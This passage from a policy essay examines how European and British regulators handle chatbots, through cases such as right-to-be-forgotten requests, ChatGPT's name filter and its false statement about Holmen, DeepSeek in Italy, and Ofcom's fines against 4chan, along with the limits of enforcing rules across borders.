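Other research helps explain the result. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models before and after unlearning in five languages and found that most of the difference was in the last layers, close to the output, while the first two-thirds had barely changed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that a model's final stage can stop revealing a fact that its earlier layers still encode. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also work out a missing fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer recalls that the woman went bankrupt might infer it from which bakery she owned and the fact that the bakery's owner went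 bankrupt.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) built a model that comes closer to having an index. They trained it on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, plus 500 shared by all articles. Facts found in only one article mostly ended up in that article's neurons. Switching off those neurons removed most of these facts but kept information that also appeared in other articles. The results were close to those of retraining.

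The switch works while the model is answering and doesn't change any parameters, so a provider could presumably use it only for requests from the EU. It would do little to make the model forget a bankruptcy that several newspapers covered, because the model is designed to keep what it learned from more than one source. A provider would also have to design the model this way before training it. This model has a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

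### The names ChatGPT would not write

A name filter is software that works without changing the model. It checks the conversation against a list of names and stops the reply if it finds one. The provider can apply the list to everyone or only to users who appear to be in a particular country.

In late 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error and ended the chat, and so did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect, and users soon found that Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza did too.

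Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* looked for reasons for the blocks. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using EU law to make OpenAI delete his data. But Zittrain had made no such demand and didn't know why his name was blocked, and Turley told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. The link between complaints and blocks is plausible but mostly a guess. ZME Science reported OpenAI's explanation that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. That name worked again within days.

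The filter evidently applied outside the home countries of the people whose names it blocked. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names were still blocked after the fix. The British newspaper couldn't get ChatGPT to write the names of an Italian, an Australian and two Americans, and an American outlet had got the same error for the professors' names. This suggests that OpenAI used one list for all users, but neither outlet compared countries systematically, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said where the filter applied.

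The name block didn't apply to every product. Landes reports in *ChatGPT’s Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns* that developers using the model through OpenAI's API got the names as usual, so the model clearly still contained information about these people.

A filter like this hides more than the disputed fact. If OpenAI blocked the woman in Lyon by name, her neighbours couldn't ask about the bankruptcy, but customers couldn't ask about her new business either. The filter would also block questions about other people with her name. There are many David Mayers, and a teacher with one in class couldn't have used ChatGPT to work on the class list. Techdirt suggested that the David Mayer filter might have been meant to protect a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant using the same name.

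Limiting the filter to the EU would spare namesakes elsewhere but not those in France. A provider could instead block only answers that connect the name with a bankruptcy. That would need a filter that assesses the meaning of the answer, and such filters miss some of the answers they should block. A visible error can also draw attention to the person, as it did to David Mayer, who became the subject of several conspiracy theories within days.

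### Filtering what the model reads

ChatGPT sometimes searches the web before it answers, and a provider can filter those search results much as a search engine delists a page. When a user in France asks about the woman, the service can remove the delisted article before passing the results to the model. For a user in New York, it can leave the article in. This has little effect on other people who share her name, because the filter blocks a specific page rather than the name.

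The method has two weaknesses. The model may have learned about the bankruptcy in training, so it could mention it without reading the article. It may also find the article through a search that doesn't include her name. If a user asks whether a bakery is reliable, the model might search for the bakery, read about the bankruptcy and then name the owner. Delisting applies to searches for a person's name, so a search engine could lawfully show the article for that search, but the chatbot's answer would connect the owner to the bankruptcy.

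OpenAI's current procedure combines these approaches but doesn't specify a method. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can ask the company to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. The request can concern a name, a phone number or a web address. OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's role in public life, the information's age and accuracy, and the public's interest in it, much as a search engine does. It promises only to keep the information out of answers, and it doesn't specify whether a removal applies in one country, across the EU or everywhere.

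### When the information was never true

Erasure is an awkward remedy for a statement the model made up. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

In March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI had broken the EU rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and "fine-tune" the model to give accurate results about him. ChatGPT could search the web by then, and noyb accepted that this might make a repeat less likely.

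Removing documents from the training data probably wouldn't have helped Holmen. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement of this kind isn't copied from a false one in the data. Deleting the true pages about Holmen could even make the model guess more, because it would have less information about him. He needed ChatGPT to look him up or admit that it didn't know, and either would help him regardless of where the person asking lived.

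Neither of noyb's complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy has produced a decision. The group filed the earlier one in Austria in April 2024, over inaccurate data and the difficulty of finding out what OpenAI held about a person. In September 2024, the Austrian authority decided it wasn't solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the complaint was with a complaint-handling unit in Ireland, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing.

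In Holmen's case, noyb tried to avoid the Irish regulator by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model. But the Irish regulator had become the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it.

### Does the model contain personal data?

European authorities have to examine each AI model to decide whether it is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, decided that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as Varytimidou reports. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people whose data went into it, and very unlikely that anyone could extract that data. The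 company has to produce evidence that the likelihood is "insignificant", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

If a model fails this test, a person's right to erasure may cover its parameters as well as its answers. In *Il diritto all'oblio alla prova dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the law scholar Orofino asks whether a right to have links removed is becoming a right to "de-training". The postcode experiment would make it hard for a company to show that unlearning had made its model anonymous, especially if anyone can download it. Jansen asks whether invented statements are personal data at all, and suggests that the answer depends on whether they look factual or fictional.

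### What a court could order

*Google v CNIL* required delisting across the EU but not worldwide. No court appears to have applied the ruling to a chatbot, so any claim about what a court would order is a prediction.

Web search is the easiest part to predict. A court could order OpenAI to leave out the bankruptcy article whenever someone in the EU asks ChatGPT about the woman by name. CHIP Online's *ChatGPT için kritik karar* (2026) reported that the European Commission put ChatGPT under tougher safety rules in August, classing it as a very large online search engine, the third after Google Search and Bing. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, so its decision doesn't settle what data protection law requires, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the comparison with Google.

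A court could order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from linking her to the bankruptcy when it answers EU users from the model's memory, and let the company choose the method. A complete block on her name would be hard to justify, since it would also hide lawful information about her and people who share her name. A narrower filter would miss some answers that make the link, and the court would have to decide how many to tolerate.

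An order to retrain or unlearn would be more contentious. If OpenAI ran one model for everyone, the order would also change what people in New York can learn, which EU law did not require of Google. OpenAI could fairly object that the order would have worldwide effect. The woman could answer that Google only pointed to somebody else's article, whereas OpenAI holds the information in its own model. A company that deletes an unlawful record from its own database deletes it for every user, and few people would object that this interferes with other countries. Her reply depends on showing that the model contains her data, a question the regulators left to be decided case by case.

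Holmen would have a better claim to a worldwide remedy than she would. Someone in New York might have a legitimate reason to read about a real bankruptcy, but nobody has much interest in reading that an innocent man killed his children. A court would still need the legal power to order a worldwide remedy, which CNIL turned out to lack in its case against Google.

The law may also change. noyb's *AI* (2026) attacked a leaked proposal from Ireland, which then held the EU's rotating presidency. According to noyb, the proposal would put AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. If governments adopted something like it, a court might be less able to order changes to a model, even if it could still order a filter.

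## What can a state do when a foreign AI company does not comply?

An order to filter or retrain a model achieves nothing if the company ignores it. A company that faces an unwelcome foreign rule can follow it for users in that country, change the product for everyone, leave the country, or carry on as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have done each of these to some extent in Italy.

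### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek for information about its service. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it. It also said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could still log in (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

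Italy's data protection authority concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. Among other failings, DeepSeek published its privacy policy only in English and stored users' data in China without the safeguards that EU law requires. A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so obeying the order would in practice have meant leaving Italy.

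More than ten months later, on 10 December 2025, officials at Italy's consumer authority, AGCM, typed a greeting into DeepSeek and got a reply. AGCM (2025) recorded the exchange in its decision on a separate complaint. DeepSeek appears to have withdrawn its app but ignored the privacy order as it applied to its website. It may have challenged the order or changed how it handled data in the meantime, but AGCM's decision mentions neither.

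AGCM complained that DeepSeek didn't properly warn people that its models sometimes invent facts. The only notices were in English and said answers were "for reference only". This time DeepSeek cooperated. It attended a hearing and offered to put a clear warning in Italian below the chat box, on the sign-up page, and inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also promised to translate its terms of use and to train its models to invent fewer facts. AGCM made these promises binding and closed the case without finding a breach. If DeepSeek breaks the promises, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches can suspend its business for up to 30 days. In April, AGCM (2026) announced that the permanent warnings were in place.

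One Italian authority had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and another had approved a plan for serving Italians better. DeepSeek had no office outside China, so Italy would have found it hard to punish the company in either case. DeepSeek probably followed the plan but not the order because adding a few sentences in Italian took almost no effort, while obeying the privacy order would have meant losing all its Italian users.

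### When a worldwide change is cheapest

DeepSeek's promises to AGCM, Italy's competition authority, apply to different groups of people. DeepSeek will show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian IP address. The warning in the chat depends on the user's language, so someone in Switzerland who writes in Italian should see it too. Better training would change the model for users everywhere.

Companies quite often change a product worldwide to satisfy one large market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because EU rules so often cause it. In Bradford's account, the market has to be too valuable to abandon, and its regulators have to be willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules also have to protect people who won't move elsewhere to escape them, such as consumers. Finally, the company has to find it impractical or expensive to sell different versions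 in different places. Put roughly, a worldwide change is cheaper than a local one when:

cost of running a separate version > profit lost by applying the rule elsewhere

Location blocks weaken the Brussels effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the EU requires a chatbot's developer to train its model without certain personal data. If a second model for other markets would cost €40 million a year and using the compliant model everywhere would reduce profit by €10 million, the company will probably use only the compliant model. But if the EU bans a single feature, and turning it off for Europeans costs €100,000, the company will keep the feature elsewhere as long as it earns more than €100,000 there. Companies are therefore more likely to apply a country's rule worldwide if it governs training than if they can satisfy it with a switch or a filter in that country alone.

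A small country has less influence over a foreign AI company. If every way of complying would cost the company more than it earns there, its cheapest option is to leave.

### What each kind of pressure needs

If a foreign AI company ignores a state's rule, the state can apply increasingly strong pressure. The table shows what each kind of pressure depends on and how it would work against DeepSeek, based on the two Italian decisions and what DeepSeek publishes.

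| Means | What it needs in order to work | Against DeepSeek in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A company that answers, and some way to check the answers | It answered within a day but left the main points unclear |
| Fine | Assets within reach, or a foreign court willing to help | It has no office outside China |
| Duty to appoint a local representative | A company willing to appoint one | It had not appointed one |
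| Pressure on app stores | Users who depend on the app | The website worked without the app |
| Pressure on payment firms | A service that takes money from local users | The chatbot is free |
| Network blocking | Internet providers that obey, and users who don't turn to VPNs | People can download its models or use another company's copy |

The duty to appoint a representative gives a regulator someone to contact, and sometimes someone to fine, but the companies that appoint one are mostly those that already intended to comply. The duty's main use against other companies may be that failing to appoint a representative is a breach a regulator can prove in minutes.

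### Demands for information

Australia's case against X shows that a demand for information can work fairly quickly even when punishment doesn't. In February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter 31 questions about what it was doing to prevent the spread of child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later, and X sent an incomplete report at the end of March. eSafety pointed out the gaps, and X sent a further response on 5 May.

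The penalty came three years later, after X had argued unsuccessfully that it didn't have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), Justice Wheelahan of the Federal Court of Australia approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. The maximum penalty was A$687,500. The judge wanted the sum to deter X and not be "simply a cost of doing business", but X can probably afford it easily. In *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*, eSafety presents the result as confirmation that companies serving Australians must obey Australian rules, a principle that may well matter more to the regulator than the money.

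Wheelahan kept X's answers confidential because they describe how X detects abuse material, and publishing them could help people avoid detection. An AI company would no doubt ask to keep details of its filters confidential too.

A regulator also has to apply the rule that fits the service. In August 2026, eSafety lost a case over a safety standard for services such as email and online chat. It argued that the standard also applied to X, because Australian law does not stop a service from belonging to more than one category. In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), Justice Raper of the Federal Court of Australia held that X was a social media service, with its own code, and could not belong to both categories. It is even easier to dispute the category of a chatbot that searches the web, draws pictures and holds private conversations.

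Large companies tend to challenge a regulator in its country's courts rather than ignore it. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content. They lost because they could not show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Meta is also disputing Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fines, as Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports. These cases take up a regulator's time and staff, but a company that brings one has accepted that the court's ruling matters.

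### Fines that nobody pays

4chan, an American message board, refused outright to comply with Ofcom's demands. In April 2025 Ofcom asked it for its assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site, and later for its worldwide revenue. 4chan sent neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), and another £520,000 in March 2026. Of that, £450,000 was for having no effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom also added penalties totalling £800 a day from 3 April until 1 June at the latest, or up to £48,000 more. 4chan's lawyer responded to the March fines with jokes about a hamster, quoted in City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*.

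Ofcom's wider record of collecting fines is poor. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, Ofcom has to find the owners and their money, sometimes in places where company registers reveal very little, and then persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. The 2019 Hague Convention is a treaty meant to make such recognition easier, but the law firm Katten notes that it excludes administrative matters, so it may well not cover regulatory fines. Individuals can also face criminal penalties in some cases, and Katten warns that they could be arrested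 if they travel to Britain.

The 2% figure is a poor guide to how a large AI company would behave. Griffiths explains that Ofcom began with small, high-risk services, most of them overseas, and expects bigger firms to be more likely both to pay and to have British assets it can pursue. OpenAI would find it much harder than 4chan to dismiss a British fine.

A site can also comply without paying its fine, and a working age check benefits children even if the state never collects the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a political blog's account of evidence that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave to MPs in October. According to that account, four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. The few others seem to have made different changes. For example, Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age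 checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the provider introduced the checks.

### Cutting a service off

In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service, or to order internet providers to block it in Britain. Ofcom calls these business disruption measures. They don't require a foreign court's help because they apply to companies that do business in Britain and have reason to obey.

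In a letter, Griffiths asks Parliament to consider making these orders easier to use. At present, Ofcom can begin the process only while a breach continues, so a site can avoid an order by blocking British users itself and then unblock them later. Ofcom also can't seek an order just because a company hasn't paid a fine. To get an interim order, it needs nearly as much evidence as for a full one. Griffiths suggests that well-founded suspicion should be enough in urgent cases, and that one order should be able to cover copies of a site that appear later. The suicide forum reappeared at a new address after blocking British users, which is a good argument for that last change.

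4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), objects in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that Ofcom wants "more or less unilateral" power to block foreign sites before an investigation starts. This objection is overstated for interim orders, because a court would still decide. It is more accurate for another of Griffiths's suggestions, that Ofcom itself could order a provider to act in an emergency, though Griffiths adds that this power would need limits and safeguards. Byrne also predicts that people will use VPNs to get round any block.

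The politician Lisa Nandy has admitted that there is "really a problem" with Ofcom's ability to enforce online safety rules and has signalled further regulation, according to Koopman (2026), *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*.

Blocking DeepSeek's website would not affect the hosts that run its published models. But many of those hosts are large cloud companies with European offices, so they could be easier to pursue than DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

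### Catching a breach

A regulator can use these measures only if it knows about the breach. In October 2026, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Ofcom had not known what Grok did with "nudification" until it investigated (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

The Italian privacy authority's check on DeepSeek is a good model for finding out whether people can reach a service. The authority tried the two app stores, the code on DeepSeek's website that led to them, and the website itself, and found that old accounts still worked. If it had looked only in the app stores, it would have concluded that DeepSeek had left Italy.

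Checking what a chatbot refuses takes more work, because the same model can obey a rule in one conversation and break it in the next. If each test is independent and a chatbot breaks the rule in a share p of relevant conversations, the chance that n tests all miss the fault is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's restrictions fail on 1% of prompts, a regulator that tries 50 prompts has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. It needs about 300 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. It should test each product separately, since Grok's restrictions differed between the app, the website and X. Testing free and paid accounts on three products would take 1,800 prompts. The regulator could repeat them from a connection in another country to see whether the restrictions depend on location, bringing the total to 3,600. Software can send that many in a day, although people may have to judge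 the doubtful answers. The regulator would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the model or its filters.

Even a large test can miss problems if the prompts don't resemble what people ask. A list of single prompts, for example, would miss the step-by-step requests that Grok's users made. The company's logs of refused and completed requests would help, but they contain private conversations. A regulator could ask the company for totals and a sample with names removed. It would also want to keep its test accounts secret so the company couldn't treat them differently.

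No regulator, including Ofcom in its Grok investigation, appears to have published repeated tests of this kind on an AI service. AGCM's officials asked DeepSeek how it was and had it explain Pythagoras's theorem, but they did this to establish what sort of service it was. To check compliance, AGCM required DeepSeek to report within 120 days that it had carried out its promises. Anyone can see whether a warning is on the page, but the promise to reduce invented facts is much harder to check because the decision doesn't specify the size of the reduction.

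### The EU's powers

The EU's Digital Services Act covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there, whom regulators can hold liable for breaches. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission supervises the largest services directly and can demand information and explanations of their algorithms. As a last resort, the Commission can have a national authority ask a court to restrict access to a service temporarily.

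Whether this law covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. Two Italian authorities disagreed about DeepSeek in late 2025. The communications regulator, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine because people increasingly use it to access online information. The competition authority, AGCM, replied that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns that function on, and not always then. Otherwise, it answers from what it learned in training. When given the greeting "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), Google returned links to a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied conversationally.

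AGCM describes the default behaviour accurately, but the Commission took a view closer to AGCom's when it classified ChatGPT as a search engine. That decision doesn't cover DeepSeek, and companies will probably keep arguing about answers that involve no search.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it regulates models as well as services. As adopted in 2024, it requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, including through its API, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

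The act exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from appointing a representative, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Recalling an open-weight model also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Like a British fine, both laws have little force against a developer with no customers, staff or money in the places they cover.

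### The American response

In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from applying British law to them. According to Katten, they argued, among other things, that Ofcom had sent its orders by email instead of through the treaty between Britain and the United States, and that the British law violates the American right to free speech.

A federal judge dismissed the forums' lawsuit against Ofcom in September 2026 because Ofcom is an agency of a foreign government, and American law protects such agencies from most lawsuits (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The forums invoked an exception for commercial activity, but the judge held that it did not apply because Ofcom was acting as a regulator. The judge also wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts to attack Ofcom rather than to defend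 themselves against it.

The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but the opinion suggests that it probably couldn't. In passages that Byrne quotes, the judge noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and don't have to enforce foreign penalties in any case. Dawes has told MPs that if foreign courts obstruct collection, Ofcom may at some point have to accept that it can't recover the money.

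Two bills in Congress would go further. The better known, the GRANITE Act, would bar American courts from enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a censorship law, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). It would also let Americans sue the foreign regulator, which Byrne, who supports the bill, says would lose its immunity. Under the House version, according to Alexandersson's *GRANITE ACT* (2026), Americans could get a ruling that the demand has no force in the United States, but could not win damages or seize foreign assets. The other bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also remove immunity, according to Byrne. Neither bill was law by mid-November, when Inserra argued in *The GRANITE Act* (2026) that GRANITE would protect Americans' speech whatever their politics.

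Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, counters that no company, wherever it is based, may sell unsafe toys to children in Britain. She told City AM that "the digital world should be no different".

Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan on its own networks, but denies that an American company must help. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who must do the blocking. A toy maker sends its goods across a border where customs officers can stop them, while 4chan only answers requests that come from Britain. But a website can easily refuse those requests, as four of the fined sites did. The burden would be heavier if every country made different demands, because a small company would have to follow the laws of nearly two hundred countries.

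Ofcom's defeat is also less widespread than Byrne suggests. By Byrne's own count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and only four, all Byrne's clients, refused. The others may not all have obeyed in full, but few seem to think defiance is worth it.

The GRANITE bill could provoke retaliation. If Americans can sue Ofcom in Washington, Britain could let its own companies sue American regulators in London. The bill would also add fairly little to the protection that American courts already seem ready to give a company like 4chan. It would mainly add the right to sue first, which the forums lacked in September.

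For AI companies, the bill's effect would depend largely on which laws count as censorship. A British rule about what a chatbot may say is an obvious candidate, unlike an Italian order about where a company stores personal data. Alexandersson notes that not every decision under the Digital Services Act would qualify either, and that the bill would not stop the Brussels effect, since companies would still change their products to keep European customers. Most large platforms also have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, whose assets EU authorities could reach. OpenAI has an office in Dublin, so the bill would protect it less than it would a small American chatbot maker with no staff or money abroad.
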